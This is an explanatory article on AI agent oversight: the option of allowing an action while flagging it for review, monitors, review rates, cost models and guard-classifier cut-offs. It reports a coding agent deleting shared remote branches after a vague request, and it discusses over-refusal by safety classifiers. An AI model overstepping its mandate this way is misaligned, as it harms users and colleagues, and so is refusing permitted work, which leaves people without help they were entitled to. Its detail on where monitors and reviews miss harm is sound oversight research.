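# Allowing an AI Action While Flagging It for Closer Scrutiny

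## What it means to allow an action and flag it

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can run commands, change files or send messages as well as write text. Organisations that use agents often pair them with a monitor, which is any system that scores actions for risk. It can be a list of rules, a second model or sometimes a person. Most actions are plainly harmless and a few are plainly harmful, but whoever oversees the agent needs a policy for the doubtful ones. The overseer can permit the action, refuse it, or suspend it until someone decides. The overseer can also let it go ahead at once and flag it for closer scrutiny, an option that many oversight designs leave out.

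Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a software project, some on the programmer's own machine and some on a remote server shared with colleagues. The user may have meant only the local branches, but the agent listed the remote ones, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

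An overseer could give four verdicts on that command:

- Allow: the deletion runs, and nobody looks at it unless something breaks.
- Allow and flag: the deletion runs just as quickly, and the case goes to a reviewer who has to look at it. The reviewer might restore the branches, ask the user what they meant, or watch the rest of the session more closely.
- Hold: the command waits until the user, or a stronger system, decides.
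- Block: the command never runs, and the agent looks for another way or stops.

Anthropic chose to block the deletion rather than allow and flag it. Auto mode, which was Claude Code's default setting by August 2026 according to Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), would refuse because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. This choice is hard to fault, since a flag would reach the reviewer after the shared branches were gone. For a branch on the user's own machine, which Git can usually recover for a while, undoing a mistake might be less disruptive than interrupting the work.

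Products and papers use different names for these verdicts, and the names can mislead. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checking layer that returns allow, warn, review or block. Under "warn", the action executes and the operator or the log receives a caution. Under "review", the action pauses for a person or a stronger automated check. Yang's earlier paper, also titled *AgentTrust* (2026), includes a formal test by which allow and warn let the action execute, while review and block do not. Any design can be classified the same way, by whether the action runs while the question is still open. The warning is "fully reversible", as Yang says, but the action that runs alongside it may not be.

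### Flags, log entries and approval requests

Yang's caution goes to "the operator/log", but notifying an operator is very different from writing to a log. Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, its method for running large computer systems, separates monitoring outputs by what they require of people. An alert means that someone must act immediately, while a ticket means that someone must act but can take a few days without any damage resulting. No one is expected to read logs unless something else prompts them to.

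A flag belongs with alerts and tickets rather than log entries, because some person or system is responsible for responding to it. The responder can be a stronger model that rereads the whole session, or software that tightens the agent's permissions. Google's definition of a ticket also requires that waiting do no damage, which matters for agents. If the only backup of a deleted file expires tonight, a flag that a reviewer won't reach until Thursday is little better than a log entry.

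The choice between flagging and logging is separate from the choice of detector. *POLAR* (2026), a checker for agents that call tools in tasks such as airline customer service, can respond to the same finding by vetoing the call, asking for consent, or, in its "Advisory" setting, logging without blocking. Advisory lets the action run, but it counts as allowing and flagging only if somebody has to read the log. It is still unclear which of the three responses works best, because the archived results for two of them conflict with the published table and the paper withholds the comparison.

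Unlike a flag, an approval request holds the action until someone responds. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, accept that human approval is useful but doubt that it scales, since a fleet of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review. They also question whether a reviewer given a lot of context and little time provides oversight or simply approves requests. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands should be approved, but Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

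Flagging an action removes the wait for approval, but it doesn't reduce the number of actions to review, and a reviewer can dismiss flags as carelessly as they approve prompts. Neglect is also harder to notice, because an unanswered approval request stops the work and eventually leads somebody to complain, while an unanswered flag interrupts nothing. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes a design for testing services that agents carry out, in which every held action has a deadline and a rule for what happens if the deadline passes. The case is then denied, sent to a higher authority or left unresolved, and the action doesn't run in any of these cases. A flagged action, by contrast, has already run, and it stands if nobody reviews it.

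### The path of a case

A monitor scores an AI's action and gives a verdict. A flagged action then goes into a queue for review, and a response follows. The monitor can score the action before or after it runs. If it scores the action afterward, which is called after-the-fact monitoring, it can still flag the action, but it is too late to hold or block it.

In trusted monitoring, a model that its operators consider safe, often a weaker one, scores the actions of a stronger model that they trust less. The operators still have to choose which verdict each score leads to.

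When an action is allowed and flagged, it proceeds and a record of it enters a queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists what such a record should contain: who owns the decision, what is at stake, the supporting evidence, the available options, a recommended action and why automation could not settle the matter. It says that escalation cannot end in an accountable verdict without a named owner. The list also includes the state "currently paused" and the event that resumes execution, so it is meant for actions that are held. For an action that has already run, it would be more useful to record what has changed and the deadline for reversing it.

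The reviewer then judges whether the action was harmful. The response may be to undo the damage, restrict the agent, correct the monitor, or close the case. Five measures describe how well this process works.

- The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags.
- Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags.
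- Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful.
- The review rate is the share of flagged actions that someone or something examines.

Anthropic published figures for its classifier that show how these fit together. The classifier blocks instead of flagging, but the arithmetic is the same. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees it stopped 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, it missed 17%, so its recall was 83%. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

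precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 83 of them along with about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision is then about 17%, meaning roughly one flag in six is a real problem. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the same monitor's precision falls to 2%. Anthropic's classifier also has a quick first stage, which errs towards stopping actions. Used alone, with one action in 1,000 harmful, it would flag 93 of the 100 harmful actions and about 8,500 harmless ones.

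Reviewing only some of the flags lowers the overall recall further. If reviewers examine half of the 483 flags, picked at random, they will see about 42 of the 100 harmful actions. A team that reports only its monitor's recall of 83% leaves out the effect of the review step.

Calculating any of these numbers also requires knowing which actions were harmful. *POLAR* acknowledges that its log of blocked calls cannot establish how many vetoes were mistaken, because nobody independently labelled the calls as harmful or harmless. Reviewing flagged cases is enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall also requires reviewing actions that the monitor passed. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. With only 52 cases, the true share of misses could also plausibly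 be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

### Designs that leave the verdict out

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a feature, still in beta on the software development platform, that lets administrators set each of an agent's tools to one of three modes. By default, tools that only read are on "Always Allow", while tools that write or delete are on "Always Ask". No mode lets an action run while marking it for review. If approving every write takes too long, an administrator's only less restrictive option is a mode in which the tool "executes silently".

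Adding more possible outcomes does not necessarily fill the gap. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, criticises existing policy engines for offering only allow and deny, and proposes six kinds of interruption instead. The table shows what each outcome in the two designs does to the action.

| Design | Outcome | What happens to the action | Nearest verdict |
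|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Always Allow | Runs without a prompt | Allow |
| GitLab | Always Ask | Waits for the user to approve or reject it | Hold |
| GitLab | Always Deny | Cannot run; the agent never sees the tool | Block |
| Tallam | Pause | Waits until a condition resolves or a timeout passes | Hold |
| Tallam | Escalate | Waits for a higher authority to answer | Hold |
| Tallam | Narrow | Runs with fewer permissions | Allow, with limits |
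| Tallam | Modify | Runs in a rewritten form | Allow, in altered form |
| Tallam | Defer | Waits for a condition, with a deadline for rechecking | Hold |
| Tallam | Rollback | Has run; the system reverses its effects where it can | Undo afterwards |

"Escalate" is the outcome most likely to confuse. Tallam calls it asynchronous, which suggests that the agent carries on in the meantime, but his definition suspends the agent until the authority responds. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* also keeps the original action blocked after escalation, and a later approval only triggers a fresh check. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines detection as flagging anomalies and then either halting execution or escalating to human oversight. This definition leaves open whether an escalated action continues, though listing halting as the alternative suggests that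 it does.

Tallam argues informally that the six interruptions cover every policy decision an agent governance system needs. Allow and flag looks like a counterexample. Tallam could reply that the architecture records every decision in a tamper-evident audit trail, including decisions to let an action pass. The trail would help an investigator who already had a reason to look, but recording a decision does not assign anyone to review a doubtful case promptly.

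*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI systems in companies, has the same gap. Its outcomes are executed, blocked, pending approval and failed. It can attach obligations to an allowed action, but the system carries them out before execution continues, which leaves no obvious place for a review afterwards. These designs probably share the gap because they descend from access control, which decides whether to let a request through. At that point a flagged action is the same as any other permitted one, since the difference lies in what people do later.

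### Report-only modes

Network security has made this distinction for decades. An intrusion detection system watches traffic and raises an alarm when something resembles an attack, while the traffic continues to its destination. An intrusion prevention system can use the same detection rules, but it sits in the path of the traffic and can drop it. Tallam similarly distinguishes mediation, where the system observes and evaluates an agent's step, from enforcement, where it blocks or changes the step.

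Many security products can also run a rule in report-only mode, usually so that operators can see what it would refuse before they enforce it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers this mode for AI agents. Its policy engine checks the same requests against both the active rules and those marked LOG_ONLY and reports the results, but the LOG_ONLY rules never affect the decision. Report-only mode applies to a whole rule, whereas allow and flag is a verdict on a single action. The reports become flags only when somebody is responsible for acting on them.

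DMARC is an email standard that lets the owner of an internet domain tell receiving mail servers how to handle messages that falsely appear to come from that domain. The owner can ask servers to reject such messages, to quarantine them (in practice, to treat them as spam), or to do nothing special, which the published record expresses as "p=none". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the standard. Under its May 2026 version, a domain owner is in "Monitoring Mode" only if the policy is "none" and the owner is receiving reports and using them to correct the domain's mail set-up.

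Many domains publish a DMARC policy that lets suspect mail through without asking for reports about it. Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, examined the million most popular domains in July 2026 and found 458,467 with a DMARC record. Only 46.9% of those fully enforced a policy of quarantine or rejection, slightly less than a month earlier. The most common record was "p=none" with no address for reports. About 91,000 domains published it, or one in five of those with any record, counting a variant that lacks only the final semicolon.

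Domain owners who do ask for reports seldom move quickly to a stricter policy. In *From Matrix to Metrics*, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) recommend starting in report-only mode, because a badly configured domain could otherwise lose legitimate mail, and working towards full rejection. They followed the 100,000 most popular domains from April to December 2025. At the start, 19,625 domains had reporting switched on and a policy that gave recipients no protection. Eight months later, 1,257 of them had moved to a policy that at least quarantined all failing mail and 968 to full rejection, together about 11%. Google and Yahoo had helped to get records published by requiring one from bulk senders since 2024, but both accept "p=none" to begin with, and neither requires the sender to collect reports.

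## When allowing and flagging is the best choice

Allowing an action risks harm, holding it delays the work, and blocking it loses useful work if the action was harmless. An overseer who allows the action but flags it avoids the delay and relies on a later review to undo some of any harm. Whether this is worthwhile depends on a few quantities, and even rough estimates of them narrow the answer considerably.

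### The cost of each verdict

A simple model needs eight quantities:

- p: the probability that the action is harmful
- H: the size of the harm
- q: the review rate, or the chance that someone examines a flag
- d: the chance that the reviewer recognises harm when it is there
- s: the recoverable share, or the part of the harm that a reviewer can still undo or prevent
- c: the cost of one review
- W: the cost of making the action wait
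- B: the cost of blocking a harmless action

The expected costs are then:

- Allow: pH
- Allow and flag: pH(1 − qds) + qc
- Hold: pH(1 − d) + c + W
- Block: (1 − p)B

If the organisation allows an action without flagging it, it bears the whole expected harm, pH. A flag reduces that harm only if someone reviews the case, recognises the harm and can still do something about it, so the expected harm falls by the fraction qds. Someone always reviews a held action, and if they recognise the harm, they prevent all of it. The cost of holding therefore doesn't depend on s, but it includes a review and a delay every time. Blocking prevents all the harm but costs B whenever the action would have been harmless.

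Suppose an agent wants to edit a large batch of customer records. A bad edit would cost the company $10,000, and backups let it recover 90% of that. A review costs $20, and the reviewer recognises four bad edits in five. Making the agent wait costs $50, and refusing a good edit costs $1,000. The table shows the expected cost of each verdict in dollars.

| Chance that the edit is bad | Allow | Flag, all reviewed | Flag, one in ten reviewed | Hold | Block |
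|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 23 | 11 | 72 | 999 |
| 1% | 100 | 48 | 95 | 90 | 990 |
| 5% | 500 | 160 | 466 | 170 | 950 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 930 | 270 | 900 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 1,140 | 3,714 | 870 | 600 |

If someone reviews every flag, flagging an edit costs less on average than allowing it without a flag when the probability p that the edit is bad is above c/(dsH). A review costs $20 (c) and saves an average of $7,200 (dsH) when the edit is bad, so the threshold is one bad edit in 360, or about 0.28%.

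Flagging remains the cheapest option until the share of bad edits, p, reaches W/(dH(1 − s)), which is 6.25%. Flagging and holding both include a review here, so the cost of the review cancels out. Holding can also prevent the last tenth of the harm, which the backups cannot recover. After accounting for the bad edits the reviewer misses, this saves an average of $800 per bad edit, which justifies a $50 delay only if at least one edit in 16 is bad. Above 31%, the overseer should block, because a reviewer who misses one bad edit in five lets too many through.

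In this example, flagging suits edits that are probably fine. An overseer who thinks the odds are even should block the edit instead. Uncertainty about p itself is not a reason to flag. All four expected losses are linear in p, so an overseer who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9% can use 5%.

An overseer without the option to flag would allow edits with a risk of up to 0.875% and hold riskier ones. At a risk of 0.875%, allowing and holding each cost $87.50, while flagging costs $44.50 if someone is sure to review the flag. Flagging saves the most at this level of risk, where it cuts the cost roughly in half.

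For an action that a monitor has picked out, p is the monitor's precision. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, Anthropic's auto mode classifier would have a precision of about 17%, and holding would be cheaper than flagging at the costs assumed here. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, precision drops to 2% and flagging is cheapest. Two companies could therefore use the same detector and be right to respond differently to the actions it picks out, because harmful actions are more common at one of them.

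### Unreviewed flags

If reviewers examine only one flag in ten, flagging still becomes worthwhile at 0.28%, but holding becomes the better choice at 0.93% instead of 6.25%. A flag then recovers only 7.2% of the expected harm. Between 0.93% and 6.25%, an overseer who assumes someone will look at the flag will wrongly flag actions instead of holding them.

The formula also gives no reason to review only a fraction of equally risky flags as a matter of policy. The cost of flagging is linear in q, so it is best to review all of them if one review is worth its $20, and none if it isn't. Within this model, reviewing one in ten makes sense only when the team has no time for more. Deterrence, which the model leaves out, is another reason for reviewing only a fraction.

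### Irreversible harm

If nothing can be recovered, s is zero and flagging costs pH + qc. That is more than allowing the action without a flag would cost at every level of risk, because the company pays people to confirm losses they cannot reduce. The agent that deleted shared branches comes close to this case if no colleague kept a copy.

Flagging can be the cheapest verdict at some level of risk only if s, the share of the harm a reviewer can recover, is greater than c/(c + W), where c is the cost of the review and W is the cost of the delay. With a $20 review and a $50 delay, a reviewer must be able to recover at least 29% of the harm. If 50% is recoverable, flagging is best between risks of 0.5% and 1.25%, a much narrower range than at 90%. The minimum recoverable share doesn't depend on the size of the harm. If the harm is a hundred times larger, flagging is best at probabilities a hundred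 times smaller, as long as enough of the harm is recoverable.

Partnership on AI classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and argues that such actions need stronger checks in real time. This is a sound rule of thumb, but the model depends on how much of the harm someone can still prevent, rather than on whether the action can be undone. Nobody can unsend an email with a password in it, but changing the password within the hour may prevent nearly all of the damage. The longer a flag waits for review, the less of the harm anyone can prevent.

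Most agent actions seem to be at least partly reversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo, and Claude judged each call without seeing the wider system around it. The 0.8% also amounts to about 8,000 calls, which could account for far more than 0.8% of the serious harm.

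That last possibility matters because s is a share of the harm, not of the cases. Suppose 95% of bad edits each do $1,000 of damage that the company can fully reverse, and the other 5% each do $181,000 of damage that it cannot. The average harm is still $10,000, but only 9.5% of the harm is recoverable, so flagging would never be the best verdict. An overseer who used the share of reversible cases as s would set it at 95% and flag too much.

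Monitors usually estimate p but not whether stepping in would help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured the effect of this omission in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They replayed an agent's run up to a chosen point, then tried carrying on, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed together along the risk scale. Making the risk scores more accurate as probabilities did not improve the decisions. Training the same kind of predictor on the value of the handover, instead of on failure, cut the average loss against the best available choice from 0.51 to 0.09.

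Zhang and colleagues then tested, on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of interventions. GPT-5.4 took over when the controller called it. Compared with a rule based on failure risk, the controller handed over less often (35% of tasks against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, and failing a household task is not the same as causing harm. But the same lesson applies to flags, because two actions with the same p can need different verdicts if a reviewer could repair only one of them.

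### How good the reviewer is

The model's hold has a long history in statistics as the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for using it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey, explains that the option makes sense only when the penalty for declining is larger than the penalty for a correct answer and smaller than the penalty for a mistake. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the simplest case, with two possible labels. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the classifier should answer when it is more than 80% sure and decline otherwise.

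Chow's rule includes a fixed price for passing a case on, but no reviewer. In the customer records example, this is equivalent to a hold with a flawless reviewer at a flat $70. Leaving flags aside, the overseer should then hold every edit with a risk between 0.7% and 93%. If the reviewer misses one bad edit in five, the range narrows to between 0.875% and 31%. The case for holding very risky actions rather than blocking them therefore depends mostly on the reviewer being nearly perfect.

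Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the fixed penalty for deferring with an expert who can be wrong. Their system learns from samples of the expert's past decisions, and defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. The expert may also have information that the classifier lacks. So reviewers should receive the cases they judge well, which are not always the cases where the monitor is most uncertain. If reviewers can't tell good from bad for some type of action, flagging it wastes their time, however uncertain the monitor is. The information they receive with a case also matters. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, have the system choose both the expert and the information to send, with a penalty for each.

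Agent oversight fits this framework, but "harmful" is a less settled label than those most classifiers use. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were dangerous. When Turan weighted a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest weighted total of errors was to escalate almost everything to a person. This result assumes a reviewer who is fresh and makes no mistakes. When Turan simulated fatigue, escalating every action was less safe than escalating only some.

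With both the reject option and learning to defer, the expert answers before the decision takes effect. This makes them holds, so neither needs a recoverable share. They also don't establish whether people and models judge an action as well beforehand as afterwards. The cost model assumes they do, since it uses the same d for both.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, give some reason to doubt that assumption. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. In one test, a model read a whole run that it knew had failed and chose one action to replace. In the other, it watched a run unfold and could replace one action just before it took irreversible effect, without knowing how the run would end. The simulation then restarted from the chosen point to test whether the replacement rescued the task. GPT-6.1 Sol was among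 the best at diagnosis after the fact but the weakest of five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. One of the two best live supervisors was a small open-weight model.

Part of that gap arose because the diagnosing model had been told of the failure and could go back to any step. Someone reviewing a flag has only some of that advantage, since they can see what happened next but haven't been told that anything went wrong. Still, small differences in d have large effects. If hindsight raised a reviewer's recognition rate from 80% to 90%, a reviewed flag would recover 81% of the harm in the records example, against 80% for a hold, so holding would never be the best verdict. If reviewers were less careful with actions that had already run, and recognised only 60% of the bad ones, the flagging range would end at 1.9%.

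The model also leaves out false accusations, where a reviewer refuses a harmless action during a hold or reverses one after a flag. Both mistakes do harm that an organisation should include in its own version of the formula.

### What a review is worth beyond the case

The analysis so far treats each action separately, but the agent or user behind an action will usually act again. Suppose an action is irreversible, and the same actor will later do another $10,000 of harm unless a reviewer recognises the first harm. Flagging is then the best verdict when the risk is between 0.25% and 0.625%, even though it cannot undo the first harm. The range is narrow because the overseer learns the same thing about the actor from a hold, which can also stop the first harm.

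Reviewed cases can also be used to improve the monitor. Computer scientists call a related problem apple tasting, because a sorter finds out whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it and never learns about the ones thrown away. *Apple Tasting* (2023) gives the example of spam filters, which get feedback mainly on the mail they let through because people often don't check the rest. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner chooses the order in which it judges cases, but it still gets no feedback on the ones it rejects.

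A monitor that blocks actions has the same difficulty, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. Letting the action run shows the outcome, but a subtle harm may go unnoticed unless someone looks for it, which is a reason to flag the action as well as allow it. If each reviewed case is worth $5 as training material, the net cost of a review falls from $20 to $15, and flagging becomes worthwhile at a risk of 0.21%. If each case is worth more than $20, it makes sense to review even actions that appear harmless.

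The feedback can mislead when people adapt to the monitor. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (2023) considers lenders and employers, who learn only from the applicants they accept, while applicants change how they present themselves to get accepted. Lessons from flagged cases could go out of date in the same way.

### Deterrence

A user who expects a review may not attempt the harmful action. In the model, p would then fall as q rises, and reviewing only some cases could be the right policy after all.

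Economists have studied deterrence since at least 1968, when Gary Becker weighed the harm from crime against the cost of preventing, detecting and punishing it. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered a firm whose profits outsiders can see only by paying for an audit. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract looks like ordinary debt, where the firm pays a set amount and is audited only when it reports that it can't. Townsend showed that random audits can do better, because they save money while "the threat of verification induces honesty". If the penalty is severe enough, the chance of an audit can be very small, but it must be above zero to discourage cheating. Townsend assumed that the auditor never makes a mistake, and that both sides know the odds of an audit and trust the auditor to keep to them.

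The chance of an audit needed to deter cheating depends on what the cheat stands to gain and lose. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), by Das, Yu and Zhang, a person who makes a false claim receives a payment and risks a penalty. If the penalty is ten times the payment, lying has no expected gain once the auditor checks one claim in ten. If the penalty is five times the payment, the auditor must check one in five. An auditor who recognises only 80% of the false claims they check must raise those rates to 12.5% and 25%.

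Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties can only help the auditor, but they count the penalty as income. In *Audit Games* (2013), Blocki, Christin and colleagues assume that punishment also harms the punisher. For example, a hospital that fines its staff heavily for privacy violations may make them fearful and less productive. In their model, the defender announces how likely each case is to be audited and how severe the punishment is, and adversaries respond with the violation that benefits them most. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) adds auditors who can each inspect only certain cases, and lets the punishment differ between targets. This is closer to a real review team, where few people can judge every type of flag.

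Some workplaces already let people act first and be checked later. *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) proposed letting employees open restricted data without prior approval, then auditing what they opened and penalising abuse. The paper uses "escalation" to mean that employees extend their own access. Hospitals have a similar practice called "break the glass", in which staff may override access rules in an emergency and auditors check afterwards. Zhao and Johnson's argument is theoretical, and according to Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash*, they advise against using the scheme for a firm's most sensitive information. That fits the cost model, since a leak can't be reversed.

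An overseer can also tell the person that a review may follow. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) studied this in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, using 56 working days of access logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. About 460 times a day, a staff member set off an alert by opening a patient's record, for example because the employee and patient shared a surname. The system allowed the access, and auditors could examine some of the alerts later. The researchers modelled budgets of 30, 50 and 70 audits a day. Under the gains and losses they assigned to a snooping employee, about 72 audits a day would make every type of snooping unprofitable.

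Warnings let auditors deter more snooping with the same number of audits. For the surname alerts, a rational snooper gives up once the chance of an audit reaches one in six. If auditors can examine only 11% of these alerts, they can warn a randomly chosen two-thirds of the users and audit one in six of those they warned. Rational snoopers who see the warning then give up, and snooping succeeds only in the remaining third of cases, which get neither a warning nor an audit. In the simulations, warnings improved the auditor's expected payoff by 16% with 30 audits a day and by 77% with 70.

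Warnings also lead honest users to give up. At Vanderbilt, 18.6% of users who saw a warning abandoned the request, and since nearly all alerts are false alarms, most of them presumably had a good reason to look. When Yan and colleagues gave more weight to each lost request and reserved more audits for repeated attempts, the gain with 30 audits shrank to 3%. If lost requests are given enough weight, the best policy is to send no warnings. Yan and colleagues also assumed a single, perfectly rational snooper and audits that catch every violation, and nobody measured whether real employees behaved better.

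All of these models involve people or firms that know about the audits and have something to lose. That is also true of a user who might lose an account, but an AI agent might not respond to the prospect of a penalty. An organisation that flags its own agents' actions should therefore justify the cost by what the reviews find, and not count deterrence as a benefit until somebody has measured it.

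### Flagging as a way to avoid deciding

An overseer who flags everything doubtful never has to refuse a request or delay anyone's work, and can point to the flag if something goes wrong. A critic could fairly say that this only looks like oversight. In a related case, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks permission after doing something irreversible.

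The cost model mostly supports this for irreversible actions. It also shows how expensive avoidance can be when harm is recoverable. At a 20% risk of a bad edit, holding the edit costs $470, while flagging it costs $580 if review is certain and $1,858 if reviewers reach only one flag in ten. The overseer who flagged the edit usually doesn't pay the difference, which is why the temptation exists.

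At a 1% risk, the objection favors the more expensive option. Holding the edit costs $90 and flagging it costs $48, so an overseer who insists on settling every case beforehand spends an extra $42 per edit to appear decisive. Requiring decisions beforehand also doesn't guarantee that they will be careful. Tuck School of Business cites a 2008 study of an investment bank where between 50% and 90% of employees had more access than they should have, although the bank was supposed to limit them to the data they needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long chain of agent actions. It recommends matching human intervention to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and lists batch review as one method.

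A manager can check whether a flag is an evasion by asking the overseer who will review the case and by when, what the reviewer could still undo at that point, and how likely harm would have to be for the overseer to have held the action instead. An overseer who can't answer has simply allowed the action, even if it is recorded as flagged.

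## How guard classifiers raise a flag without stopping the action

A guard classifier reads a request, a response or an action and returns a risk score. Whoever runs the classifier chooses one or more cut-offs and decides which verdict applies to each range of scores.

Anthropic has used similar detectors both with and without blocking. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of vetted organisations and used probes, a kind of classifier that takes little compute, to watch for three categories of cybersecurity work. *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's system card, says a triggered probe did not block the exchange because the users were trusted defenders. Claude Fable 5, which went on general release in June, came with classifiers that do block. The cost model supports this difference, since a request for a working exploit is much more likely to be harmful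 from an anonymous member of the public than from a vetted security team.

### Moving the cut-offs

A single cut-off score gives two verdicts, usually allow and block. Adding a second cut-off creates a middle band, where an action can go ahead with a flag. In an invented example, a monitor scores 100,000 actions from 0 to 100, and 100 of those actions are harmful.

| Score | Harmless actions | Harmful actions | Share harmful |
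|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 95,000 | 5 | 0.005% |
| 20–49 | 4,000 | 10 | 0.25% |
| 50–79 | 800 | 25 | 3% |
| 80–100 | 100 | 60 | 37.5% |

If the only cut-off is at 80, the monitor blocks 60 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones, and 40 harmful actions run without a flag. Lowering the cut-off to 50 blocks 25 more harmful actions but also 800 more harmless ones. With cut-offs at both 50 and 80, the monitor blocks the same 160 actions as with the single cut-off at 80, and the 825 actions between the two cut-offs run with a flag. Raising the upper cut-off turns some blocks into flags, and lowering it does the reverse. Moving the lower cut-off changes how many cases the reviewers receive.

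Moving the lower cut-off from 50 to 20 would add 4,010 flags and catch ten more harmful actions, a rate of about 0.25%. At the costs in the customer records example, a review pays for itself only if at least 0.28% of cases are harmful, so the extra flags would lose money. The loss is easy to miss because 0.72% of all 4,835 flagged actions would still be harmful, well above the break-even point. An overseer should therefore judge a cut-off by the cases it adds. At the same costs, the best policy is to allow the two lowest bands, flag the third and block the fourth.

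Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets a low cut-off for blocking, so its cybersecurity classifiers block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting more refusals of harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. This kind of caution can lower a model's test scores. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers.

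Moving a classifier's cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an attempt to build a better classifier. When Fable 5's biology classifier is triggered, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses and retrained it, which cut these fallbacks by about 85%. It also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from greater permissiveness.

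### What a score means

An overseer could use the thresholds from the cost model directly if the monitor's scores were calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 5% of actions with a score of 5% were harmful. Many aren't. OpenAI's moderation interface returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful content, but Microsoft Learn's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* warns against reading these numbers as probabilities. A message that scores 0.9 is more likely to break the rules than one that scores 0.5, but that doesn't mean 90% of messages scoring 0.9 break them.

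Users of an uncalibrated monitor can work out the probabilities themselves by having people label a random sample from each score band and calculating the share that is harmful. The sample needs to come from real traffic because that share depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose a certain score is ten times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. In a test set where half the actions are harmful, 91% of the actions with that score are harmful. In live traffic where one action in 1,000 is harmful, the figure is 1%, so nearly all the actions an overseer blocks at that score will be harmless.

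Developers can also choose a cut-off by minimising a weighted sum of errors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary prompts and 5 to the share of attacks missed. These weights apply to rates, whereas Turan weighted individual cases, which is why they look like the reverse of Turan's choice to weight a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, there are 999 harmless prompts for every attack, and Kramár and colleagues' weights make one missed attack about 100 times as bad as one false alarm.

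### A cheap check followed by a costly one

Running a capable classifier on everything is expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described Anthropic's first such system, which guards against attempts to get dangerous information, such as help with weapons, out of Claude. The system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Developers can reduce the cost with a cascade, which runs a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on the cases the first check flags. Claude Code's auto mode also has two stages.

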